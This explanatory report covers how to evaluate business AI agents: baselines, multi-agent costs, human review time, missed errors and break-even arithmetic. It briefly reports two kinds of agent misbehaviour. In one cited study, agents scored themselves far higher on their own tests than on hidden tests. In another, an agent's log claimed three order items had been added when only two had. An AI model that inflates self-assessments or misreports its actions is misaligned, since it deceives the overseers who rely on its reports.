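*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple coding agent with a commercial one on a demanding task, building a working agent for a business. The benchmark covers seven business jobs, including checking supplier invoices against contracts. To reward consistency, it scores each test case by the lowest result from three separate attempts to build the agent. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in a fairly simple agent that does all its coding through a command line, and 51.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent,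 with about the same number of tokens.

Claude Code came out ahead, at 59.1%, when instructed to test and improve its work, although it then used two to three times as many tokens. Adding a similar step to the simple agent lowered its score to 44.7%. About ten of the eleven points lost came from the invoice job, where the score fell from 97% to 26%, so this is weak evidence that self-improvement does harm in general. With GPT-5.5, the commercial agent, OpenAI's Codex, scored 33.3% and the simple agent 11.9%, though Codex did not have to stay within the simple agent's limits.

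Specialized agents can also be worth having. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose agent with agents designed for particular benchmarks, using the same models. The specialized agent was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on fixing software, but the general-purpose agent was usually cheaper. A minimal agent is therefore an unfair baseline if it lacks something the job plainly requires, such as a way to open photographs when the job involves them.

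Some companies sell teams of agents, in which one might read the refund request, another check the policy and a third review the decision. A team uses more tokens than one agent doing the same job in the same way, so a fair test of teamwork gives both the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) ran this test on questions that require several facts in sequence. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat the teams. The suggested explanation is that agents lose information when they send messages to each other. If the agent that checks the policy sees only the first agent's summary of the request, and the summary omits the delivery date, it can't recover the date by reasoning further.

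Teams sometimes do better at equal budgets. *AgentBalance* (2025) describes a method that chooses a team's models first and then decides which of them communicate. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its team scored 71.9% at the tightest token budget, about ten points more than two other team designs, and baselines that used a single model often did worse. A likely reason for the different conclusions is that these teams could combine models of different strengths and prices. A team of identical models lacks that advantage to offset the tokens it uses to communicate.

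Definitions of "equal budget" vary in strictness. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave single agents and teams the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. The single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while the teams took 27.7, and the study does not describe a token limit for individual runs. The 2026 protocol is stricter because it counts every token that any agent in the team produces, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents, and enforces a ceiling on each run.

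An agent and its alternative also have to be tested on the same tasks. In an industrial maintenance competition, single agents used an average of 121,000 tokens per task, nearly twice as many as teams. These figures don't show whether teams are cheaper, because, as *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) explains, the single agents were given a different set of tasks, dominated by work-order decisions that took 244,000 tokens each.

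Comparing agents at equal budgets helps researchers find out why an agent succeeds, but it can mislead a buyer. A single agent may stop improving after some amount of reasoning, while a team of agents keeps improving with a larger budget. If a few more correct refunds are worth the extra dollars, the wholesaler should buy the team, even though it would lose at equal cost. To decide, the wholesaler needs to know how many refunds each option gets right at different budgets.

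### People, with and without a chatbot

Testing a clerk working alone shows how hard the requests are. The agent makes 188 right decisions, only two more than the clerk's 186. The remaining mistakes may be on requests where the photograph is too blurred for anyone to be sure.

Giving the clerk an ordinary chatbot tests whether letting a language model act alone improves decisions. The clerk can paste in an email, ask for a summary and a draft reply, and then make the decision. If the clerk with the chatbot does as well as the agent, the agent's freedom to act does not improve the decisions, and any advantage has to come from saving the clerk's time. Evaluations that compare an agent only with an unaided person credit the agent with help that the person could have had from a chatbot for a small subscription.

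Human performance also depends on how evaluators set up the test. An experienced clerk with ten minutes and access to the order system will do much better than a temporary worker with one minute and a printed policy. Pay matters too, because a fixed amount per decision gives people a reason to hurry, while a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to check their work. The same agent could therefore beat one of these people and lose to another.

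Published evaluations often leave out details of their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Forty-nine report a human baseline, but only one states how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, how the evaluators recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test. A company could use the same list for a trial of refunds, adding how it paid the participants.

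People are an unfair baseline when they lack tools that the agent has, or when their time includes learning a policy that the company's own staff already know. They are also the wrong baseline for work that a script already does, such as the wholesaler's routine invoices.

### Rules for choosing a baseline

The user has to be able to choose the alternative in practice, as Sharpe required of a fund's benchmark. A wholesaler with no programmer can't use a custom script unless it pays someone to write one, and no one can use a method that needs the right answers in advance. For the refunds, the main baseline should be whatever the wholesaler would do without the agent. Simpler alternatives are still worth running, since they take little time and can reveal a faulty test.

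The evaluator should also name the main baseline, its settings and the measure of success before seeing any results. With seven alternatives and several versions of each, a seller can nearly always find one that the agent beats, and a sceptic can usually find one that did well by chance. Publishing all the results makes such selection harder to hide.

The agent and the simple alternative need comparable tuning effort. If engineers spend three weeks improving the agent's instructions and five minutes on the prompt for the single call, the result may reflect the engineers' time more than the agent's design. Tuning can also greatly affect cost. On a question-answering test, Kapoor and colleagues cut the cost per question by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy, by searching for shorter sets of examples to put in the prompt.

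Tuning and final testing should use different requests. When Srivastava and colleagues let models write their own tests and improve their agents against them, 65% of the builds reached a nearly perfect score on those tests. In a subset of Claude Opus 4.8's builds, self-assigned scores rose by an average of 16.9 points, while hidden-test scores rose by only 3.2. A wholesaler that tunes the agent, the rule and the single call on March's requests should test all three on April's.

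Finally, the comparison should include each alternative's own costs. The rule takes a programmer's time to write, the single call requires collecting the order records, and the clerk earns wages. How much a one-off cost adds to each request depends on how many requests it is spread over. Kapoor and colleagues' shorter prompts cost money to find, and became cheaper overall than the standard ones only after about 1,350 questions. At 200 requests a month, the wholesaler would take nearly seven months to reach that number. The comparison should also include the time people spend checking each alternative's results. This applies even to the rule, because someone may have to review its refusals when a shop complains.

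## What human review and correction cost

Suppose the wholesaler buys the refund agent, and the clerk who used to decide the 200 monthly requests now supervises it. The clerk writes its instructions, answers its questions, reads its decisions and fixes the wrong ones. Some decisions wait until the clerk has time to read them, and the clerk misses a few wrong ones. The time spent on each task, the delays and the missed errors need separate measurements because they depend on different things. For example, review time depends on how many decisions the agent makes, while correction time depends on how many it gets wrong.

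| Cost | Unit | How to measure it | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Hours at the start, then hours per change | Time sheets, edit histories | Too low, because people forget early attempts that failed |
| Watching the agent and answering it | Minutes per task | Activity logs | Either way, because an open window doesn't prove anyone is watching |
| Reviewing output | Minutes per item, whether right or wrong | Timed trials | Often too high, because people take more care in a trial |
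| Correcting or redoing work | Minutes per error found | Timed trials, logs | Too low if the clock stops before the correction is rechecked |
| Waiting for review | Hours from the agent finishing to someone starting the review | Time stamps | Left out, because nobody gets paid to wait |
| Errors that get through | Errors per 100 items, and the cost of each | Audits of a random sample | Too low if the firm counts only complaints |

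A timed trial is the best way to measure review time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) timed people with and without an AI assistant as they checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The assistant cut review time by 24% to 34%, depending on the legal requirement, and reduced errors.

Without a trial, review time is a guess, and that guess can greatly change the estimated cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates staff checking cases that an AI system has flagged in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. It assumes five minutes per flag, whether the flag is right or wrong, and also tries 2.5 and ten minutes. If staff check only flagged cases, doubling the minutes per flag doubles the cost without correcting any more errors.

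Activity logs are cheaper than trials but harder to interpret. If the clerk's average review falls from two minutes to thirty seconds, the clerk may have become more skilled or stopped reading. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, warn that when expert reviewers resign, their junior replacements may trust AI output more and approve it faster. The log would record those faster approvals as a saving.

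Waiting is easy to log but hard to price. If the agent makes 32 decisions a day and the clerk can review 30, the backlog grows by two a day and reaches 40 after twenty working days. A late refund costs the wholesaler no wages, but it may cost a customer. (Delays of this kind are a particular problem in software, where changes wait for code review.)

Someone has to audit finished work to count the errors that get past review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends auditing work done both with and without AI, and not telling the auditors which is which. Small audits prove little about rare errors, because even if 100 audited decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

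Auditors may also disagree about what an error is. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI system's clinical decisions contained an error and whether they were unacceptable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.28 for errors and 0.04 for unacceptability. A refund is usually easier to judge than a diagnosis, but the wholesaler should still have two people audit some of the same decisions to see how often they agree.

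In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members separately reviewed an agent's reports on ten scholars. The study recorded what share of the findings both would use, how long each review took, why they rejected findings and what they added. It didn't compare the agent with people writing the first draft, so it can't show whether the agent saved time.

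### Surveys

Surveys are the cheapest but weakest way to estimate the cost of oversight. The press now calls this work "botsitting" (Hale, 2026, *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*). *Botsitting*, by rawveg, describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia.

People are poor judges of how AI affects their own time. In a randomized trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. An error that large could easily exceed the checking time a survey is trying to estimate. Survey respondents also decide for themselves what counts as supervision, so one person might include rewriting a prompt while another includes only looking for mistakes.

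Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* reports a survey by Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp on "workslop", AI content that looks professional but lacks substance. About 40% of American workers had encountered it, and each case took around two hours to rework. The researchers estimated from this that a company of 10,000 people would lose about $9 million. That total sounds more dramatic than the equivalent $900 per employee, and both figures rely on workers' memories of work that annoyed them. Scott's article appears on the website of Workday, which sells software to employers.

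Surveys are better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring its size. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so, but it suggests that a low number of reported checking hours may mean employees skipped checks, not that the output needed few.

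### The price of an hour

An hour of review costs a firm more than the reviewer's hourly wage. Suppose the reviewer is a clerk who earns $52,000 a year for 2,080 paid hours, or $25 an hour. Payroll taxes, insurance, software and office space add $20,000 a year. After holidays, sick days and training, the clerk works 1,600 hours, so each hour costs the firm $72,000 ÷ 1,600, or $45. Two minutes of review then cost $1.50, compared with 83 cents at the $25 wage.

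This full cost is the right price if the firm would otherwise hire fewer people or give the clerk other useful work. It is too high if the clerk checks the agent in an occasional spare half-hour, since the firm pays for the clerk's desk either way. It may be too low if the only person who can check the agent is a senior specialist with more valuable work to do.

Evaluators should keep setup costs separate from the costs of each task. If the clerk spends 40 hours writing and testing instructions, setup costs $1,800. Over a year of 2,400 requests, this comes to 75 cents per request, but if the wholesaler stops using the agent after three months, it comes to $3. Review costs $1.50 per request either way.

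Published studies that report human work often combine one-time setup and work that grows with the number of cases into a single total. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), which used AI to analyse software defects, reports that people spent roughly 100 to 150 hours designing prompts, correcting output and validating results. This is more detail than most studies give, but a company with twice as many defects couldn't tell from the total whether to expect 150 hours or 300.

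Only the oversight that an AI agent adds to existing review counts against it. In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critic on the Canadian legal website Slaw rejects the claim that checking cancels out AI's value to lawyers, partly because the claim assumes that people rarely make mistakes. If a senior lawyer already reads every junior's draft, spending the same time on an AI draft instead adds no oversight. A commenter replied that looking for invented court cases is a new burden. Both points are reasonable, and a firm can settle the matter for its own work by timing its reviews of AI drafts and juniors' drafts.

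### Why checking can be harder than doing

Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision support at Georgia Tech, describes the "verification burden" in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished from The Conversation. People who write something generally know when they have finished, but someone checking it has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

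Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced much better than what they only read. So a clerk who only reads the agent's refund reply may have to look up the order, which a clerk who wrote the reply would probably remember. Airport security screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, which suggests that the clerk will get worse at spotting bad refunds as the agent makes fewer of them. Another study Feigh cites found that people are less likely to fix mistakes that take more work to fix.

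The burden is also organizational. In 1985 the engineer David Woods described a "double bind" in which the machine makes the decisions in practice but a person remains responsible for them. As Feigh acknowledges, these studies don't establish how much work checking takes in every setting. Memory tests and baggage screening help explain why review is difficult, but they don't measure how many minutes it takes to check a refund.

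Lijo offers a simple model of how long someone should check. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa, unrelated to the measure of agreement) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking find the most, and each further minute finds less. If q is the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error found in review, and c the minutes lost if it gets through, the checking time that minimizes the total is

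V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Below the error rate q†, checking takes more time than it saves. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for R and 600 for c, q† is about 0.85%. The next table applies these values to an agent that makes an error in 10% of its drafts, and compares a reviewer who knows this rate with one who thinks it is 1%.

| | Knows the rate is 10% | Thinks the rate is 1% |
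|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of errors caught | 92% | 15% |
| Drafts with an error that gets through | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Total minutes per draft, including later repairs | 18.3 | 51.8 |

The overconfident reviewer spends twelve minutes less reviewing each draft but takes up over half an hour more of the firm's time overall, so review time alone is a misleading basis for deciding whom to promote.

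The model also implies that a better agent won't always improve the finished work. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a well-informed reviewer spends less time checking, and the error rate of the finished work stays at 0.85%. The finished work improves only when the agent is good enough to need no checking. Showing that an agent has reached that point takes 352 audited drafts with no errors.

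These exact results depend on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried other shapes, the formula for checking time no longer held, but overconfidence still never improved the work. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, which checked nine figures in each of a set of business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, since they get tired and the AI reviewer was told its costs explicitly.

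### How well people catch agents' errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once and could step in at any time. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. In another job, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although only two were in the cart.

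The second study tested three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a flowchart doesn't show how the agent carried out each step.

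In the third study, participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the standard display or a new one built around the checklist. They had about five minutes per answer.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
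| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard display.

The catch rate may be lower than 54% in everyday work. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and half the answers had one. They could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But someone with more than five minutes and a real stake in the answer might do better.

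In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check, and sometimes had a defect that no check revealed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews, people said they checked less after an agent had succeeded several times.

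People miss errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors. A firm that assumes its reviewers catch nearly everything will underestimate the cost of the errors that remain, whether the agent or the clerk it replaces did the work.

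Review is more tedious when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that 1.47% of AI summaries of clinical notes contained invented material. At that rate, a doctor would have to read about 68 summaries, on average, to find one with an invention, and a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries would have about 147.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant has had mixed results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people checking AI output. According to Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, people were right 62.5% of the time alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% with one of two assistants. With help, the share of AI errors they caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, but they got better at accepting good output, so their overall accuracy changed little.

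In the court study, by contrast, the assistant's help improved both speed and accuracy. The assistant cited passages in the case file, so people could check its claims directly, which may explain the difference.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, also found a large benefit. They planted errors in a research paper that an AI agent had written and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Reviewers with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while those who could also question an "audit agent" found 3.50. Each group had only four people, and the second group also had the research agent's full records, which may account for part of the gain. Of the 33 problems that group reported, 19 did not match a planted error. Some of those may have been real, but checking them would take time.

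### Testing a review step by assigning it at random

A firm can test whether a review step helps by choosing at random which cases get reviewed, then comparing the reviewed work with the unreviewed work. This comparison doesn't work if reviewers choose the cases, because they will probably pick the suspicious ones, and the reviewed work may then contain more errors even if review helps.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned reviews to individual actions within an agent's tasks. Each time the agent proposed an action, such as cancelling an order, the software either carried it out or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The agent then carried on, and the software made the same random choice for its next action. Because the reviews were random,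 the difference in final success between reviewed and unreviewed cancellations estimates the effect of reviewing a cancellation.

On the retail tasks in tau-bench, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made an agent built on GPT-5 nano more successful, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear. In ToolSandbox, which simulates tasks on a phone, reviewing all time and calculation actions raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing only the step that builds a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A firm could therefore get more from its reviewers by having them focus on a few error-prone steps.

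Such findings need a second test, because Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups of actions in ToolSandbox, and chance alone would make two or three of them look significant. The effects of separate reviews can't be added together, since a later review may catch the same error as an earlier one. A firm therefore has to estimate the effect of a rule such as "review every cancellation" as a whole. Sawarni and colleagues did this for nine rules on the retail tasks, and all nine had a positive estimated gain over no review.

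The same method can be used when people supervise stronger agents, but the effect sizes may differ because the reviewer in these experiments was another AI model and the agents used fairly small models. Suppose the wholesaler tosses a coin for each of 400 refund decisions over two months to decide whether to review it. An auditor later finds that 188 of the 200 unreviewed decisions were right, compared with 196 of the 200 reviewed ones. Review raised accuracy by four percentage points at $1.50 per decision, so preventing one wrong decision cost $1.50 ÷ 0.04, or $37.50.

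If a wrong refund costs the wholesaler $100, review appears worthwhile. But the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points, so preventing an error could cost anywhere from $19 to over $800. The wholesaler needs more data to be sure. It should also leave very large refunds out of the experiment and review all of them, since one bad payment could cost more than the experiment is worth.

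### Automated review

AI reviewers cost far less than people. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents built on seven models. A separate, cheaper model, called a critic, gave the best value. It inspected the finished work, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent for repair. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, critics raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and total cost by 13% to 25%. Making the agent keep working when it tried to finish raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost by 60% to 76%.

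Zhang and colleagues then added either more critics, working separately, or more rounds of review and repair. Without a critic, the agents solved 56.8% of the tasks.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per trial | Extra cost per extra success, compared with one critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 | $7.60 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 | $4.80 |
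| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $4.80 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $8.80 |

Most of the improvement came from the first critic. Four rounds of review cost 15 cents more per trial than four critics because the agent had to resume work after each round. The agent solved only 0.3% more of the tasks with four rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second round raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

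Even with four rounds, the agents failed a third of the tasks, so someone would still have to check the results. Automated review saves human time only if it lets people check fewer items or check them faster, and the experiment didn't measure either.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

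Litvak did not count false alarms, which can cancel the saving. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 AI judgements on compliance tasks and found that showing some AI reviewers a long account of how the work was done made them confidently reject correct work. If a person has to investigate every rejection, an AI reviewer that often rejects correct work can create more human work than it saves.

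### Costs that fall on other people

A company can reduce its own oversight cost by checking less and leaving errors for others to find. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that poorly checked AI output moves work to judges, teachers, clients and colleagues, who have to correct or reject it. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a lawyer who filed a document citing court cases that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and an appeal court had to overturn the order. The lawyer's time sheet would have shown the short time spent drafting but not the courts' extra work.

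Accurate AI output can also create work for outsiders. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. When an AI company reports such flaws, the maintainers of the affected software, who are often volunteers, have to read each report, reproduce the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company reports 5,000 flaws and maintainers fix 200 of them in the first few months. If reading and reproducing took an hour per report, the 5,000 reports would take one person about three years, not counting time spent on fixes.

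The reports could still be valuable even if few of the flaws had been fixed, because repairs take time and some of the flaws could do serious damage if attackers found them first. But the number of flaws found measures only the AI's output. Users benefit mostly from the fixes, and much of the work of making them falls on people who never chose to use the agent.

An evaluation should therefore state whose costs it includes. The wholesaler's accounts may leave out the hour that a shopkeeper spends disputing a wrongly refused refund. If the shopkeeper then switches suppliers, the wholesaler loses a customer, probably too late for anyone to connect the loss with the agent.

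## Calculating the net gain and the break-even point

Once a firm knows how long review takes and how many errors reviewers miss, it can compare the cost of a task done with the agent to the cost of the alternatives. Suppose the wholesaler wants an agent to prepare customs forms for imported shipments (the figures are again invented). A clerk needs a little over two hours for each shipment, which costs the firm $100. The agent uses $4 of computing, and the clerk then spends about half an hour checking its forms, which costs $25. If the clerk finds a mistake, he or she discards the forms and does the job from the beginning. If the clerk misses a mistake, customs holds the shipment, and the delay costs $500 on average.

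### The cost formula

The expected cost of a task is

C = a + r + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

| Symbol | Meaning | Customs example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cost of running the agent | $4 |
| r | Cost of reviewing its output | $25 |
| p | Agent's success rate | 70% |
| d | Share of failures the reviewer catches | 80% |
| H | Cost of a person doing the task | $100 |
| L | Loss from a missed error | $500 |

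The firm pays a for the agent and r for review on every shipment. The agent fails on a share 1 − p of shipments. The reviewer catches a share d of those failures, and a person redoes each one at a cost of H. Each failure the reviewer misses costs L. The expected cost per shipment is therefore C = a + r + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L], and the net gain over having a person handle the shipment is H − C.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never rejects good forms, and that a clerk who redoes a failed task makes no mistakes and takes as long as if the agent had never tried. The assumption about time often understates the agent's net gain, because the clerk may only need to correct one field. The formula also leaves out setup costs.

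If the reviewer catches every failure, d is 1 and the last term disappears. The agent then costs less than a person when

p > (a + r) ÷ H

The firm spends $29 on every shipment for a probability p of avoiding $100 of labour, so the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 29% of the time. An agent that fails on most shipments can therefore be worth using, as long as reviewing its work costs much less than doing the work by hand. If review cost $60 instead of $25, the agent would have to succeed more than 64% of the time.

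### Missed errors

With perfect review, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would cost $59 per shipment. But this clerk catches only 80% of failures. Of every 100 shipments, the agent fails on 30, the clerk catches 24 of those, and six get through. The expected cost per shipment is $4 + $25 + $24 + $30, or $83, so the agent saves $17 rather than $41.

The next table shows how far each figure could move, with the others unchanged, before the saving disappeared.

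| | Example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 61% |
| Review cost | $25 | $42 |
| Share of failures caught | 80% | 66% |
| Loss from a missed error | $500 | $783 |

The required success rate has risen from 29% to 61% only because the reviewer misses one failure in five. If the reviewer caught only about 54% of failures, as people did with an agent's wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, the agent would cost $114 per shipment, more than the clerk.

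Small shortfalls in both rates could also eliminate almost all of the saving. If the success rate were 65% and the catch rate 75%, the agent would cost $99. False alarms would reduce the saving too, since a clerk who wrongly rejected 10% of the good forms would add $7 per shipment.

### The agent and a simple retry method

The wholesaler could instead use a simpler AI system, a short script that asks a language model to fill in the forms and calls it again if a field is missing. Suppose the script costs $1 per shipment and succeeds 68% of the time, and the clerk reviews the results the same way.

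| Cost per shipment | Agent | Retry method | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $4.00 | $1.00 | |
| Review | $25.00 | $25.00 | |
| Doing or redoing the work | $24.00 | $25.60 | $100.00 |
| Missed errors | $30.00 | $32.00 | |
| Total | $83.00 | $83.60 | $100.00 |

The agent saves $17 compared with the clerk, but the retry method alone saves $16.40. Nearly all of the benefit comes from using AI at all, and the elaborate agent adds only 60 cents.

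At $45 an hour, that 60-cent lead pays for only 48 seconds of the clerk's time, so it would disappear if the agent's forms took a minute longer to check. If the agent needed 40 more hours of setup than the script, the firm would have to process 3,000 shipments to recover the cost.

It would also be hard to confirm that the lead exists. Each percentage point of success is worth $1.80 here, so the agent has to succeed at least 1.7 points more often to justify its extra $3 of computing. It succeeds two points more often, but measuring that difference to within two points either way would take about 4,100 shipments with each method. (Running both methods on the same shipments could reduce this number.)

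### Charging people for their own mistakes

So far we have assumed that the clerk never makes mistakes, which biases the comparison against the agent. Suppose the clerk makes a mistake on 5% of shipments, that nobody checks the clerk's work, and that these mistakes also cost $500 each. The clerk's true cost becomes $100 + 5% × $500, or $125 per shipment. Because the clerk will sometimes make a mistake when redoing a failed task, the agent's cost rises too, but only from $83 to $89.

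Counting human errors raises the agent's saving over the clerk from $17 to $36, and the agent remains cheaper until a missed error costs about $2,136. If the clerk's error rate were above 7.9%, fewer errors would get through with the agent than without it, and the agent would be cheaper however much an error cost. The agent is still only $1 cheaper than the retry method, which would cost $90, so counting human errors makes a strong case for using AI but hardly changes the case for choosing this agent.

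People's error rates can be high. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 licensed accountants do the month-end accounts for four fictional or simplified cases. They scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts.

The tasks, however, were simplified versions of ones that Mercor, the company behind the study, had designed to make AI models fail. They contained realistic traps that compounded, so overlooking one number could ruin a score, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The wholesaler shouldn't assume its clerk is wrong 63% of the time, and would learn more by auditing some of the clerk's forms alongside the agent's.

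### Reviewing only some of the work

Reviewing everything costs $25 per shipment, so the firm may want to check only some of the forms. Catching a failure saves the loss L but means paying H to redo the work. If a form has a chance q of being wrong, reviewing it is therefore worthwhile when

q × d × (L − H) > r

In the example, q has to exceed 25 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or about 7.8%. The agent fails on 30% of shipments, so reviewing every form is much better than reviewing none, which would cost $154 per shipment. But if software could identify a group of forms with a failure rate below 7.8%, the clerk should not review that group.

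Suppose the software flags 40 of every 100 forms for review. Those 40 include 24 of the 30 failures if the flagging is weak and 28 if it is strong.

| Per 100 shipments | Review everything | Weak flag | Strong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms reviewed | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Failure rate among unreviewed forms | | 10% | 3.3% |
| Failures that get through | 6 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Cost per shipment | $83.00 | $87.20 | $74.40 |

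The weak flag finds 80% of the failures and cuts reviewing by 60%, but it loses money because one in ten of the forms it passes is wrong.

Even the strong flag loses money if it raises the average loss from a missed error above $613. This could easily happen, because a flag that looks for blank fields or relies on the agent's own uncertainty estimates will tend to catch obvious mistakes and miss plausible ones. A plausible but wrong tariff code might affect every shipment for a year before anyone notices it.

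Choosing which cases to check by what an error would cost has the opposite effect. Suppose one shipment in ten contains wine, and a mistake costs $4,100 on wine and $100 on anything else, so the average is still $500. If the clerk checks only the wine, the cost falls to $60.50 per shipment, because a missed error on the other goods only means redoing the forms. If the clerk checked the same number at random, the cost would be $146.90.

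OpenAI's communications team uses this kind of arrangement for speaking requests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). An agent handles low-risk requests automatically and sends riskier ones to a person. OpenAI gives no error rates for the requests that nobody reads, so it's unclear how much the arrangement saves. A firm using this arrangement should keep reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged work, or it won't notice when the failure rate rises. In the customs example, checking 5% of the unflagged work would cost at most $1.25 per shipment.

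### GDPval's cost calculation

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare each result with a professional's version without being told which is which. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also estimated the cost of using the models. In their main scenarios, an expert reviews the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, either does the task themselves or asks the model to try again.

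For a single attempt, their formula is the one above with d set to 1. Experts took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to do a task and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's version. The model's success rate was the share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to the professional's.

| Model | Success rate | Times cheaper, ignoring review | One attempt, with review | Repeated attempts, with review |
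|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

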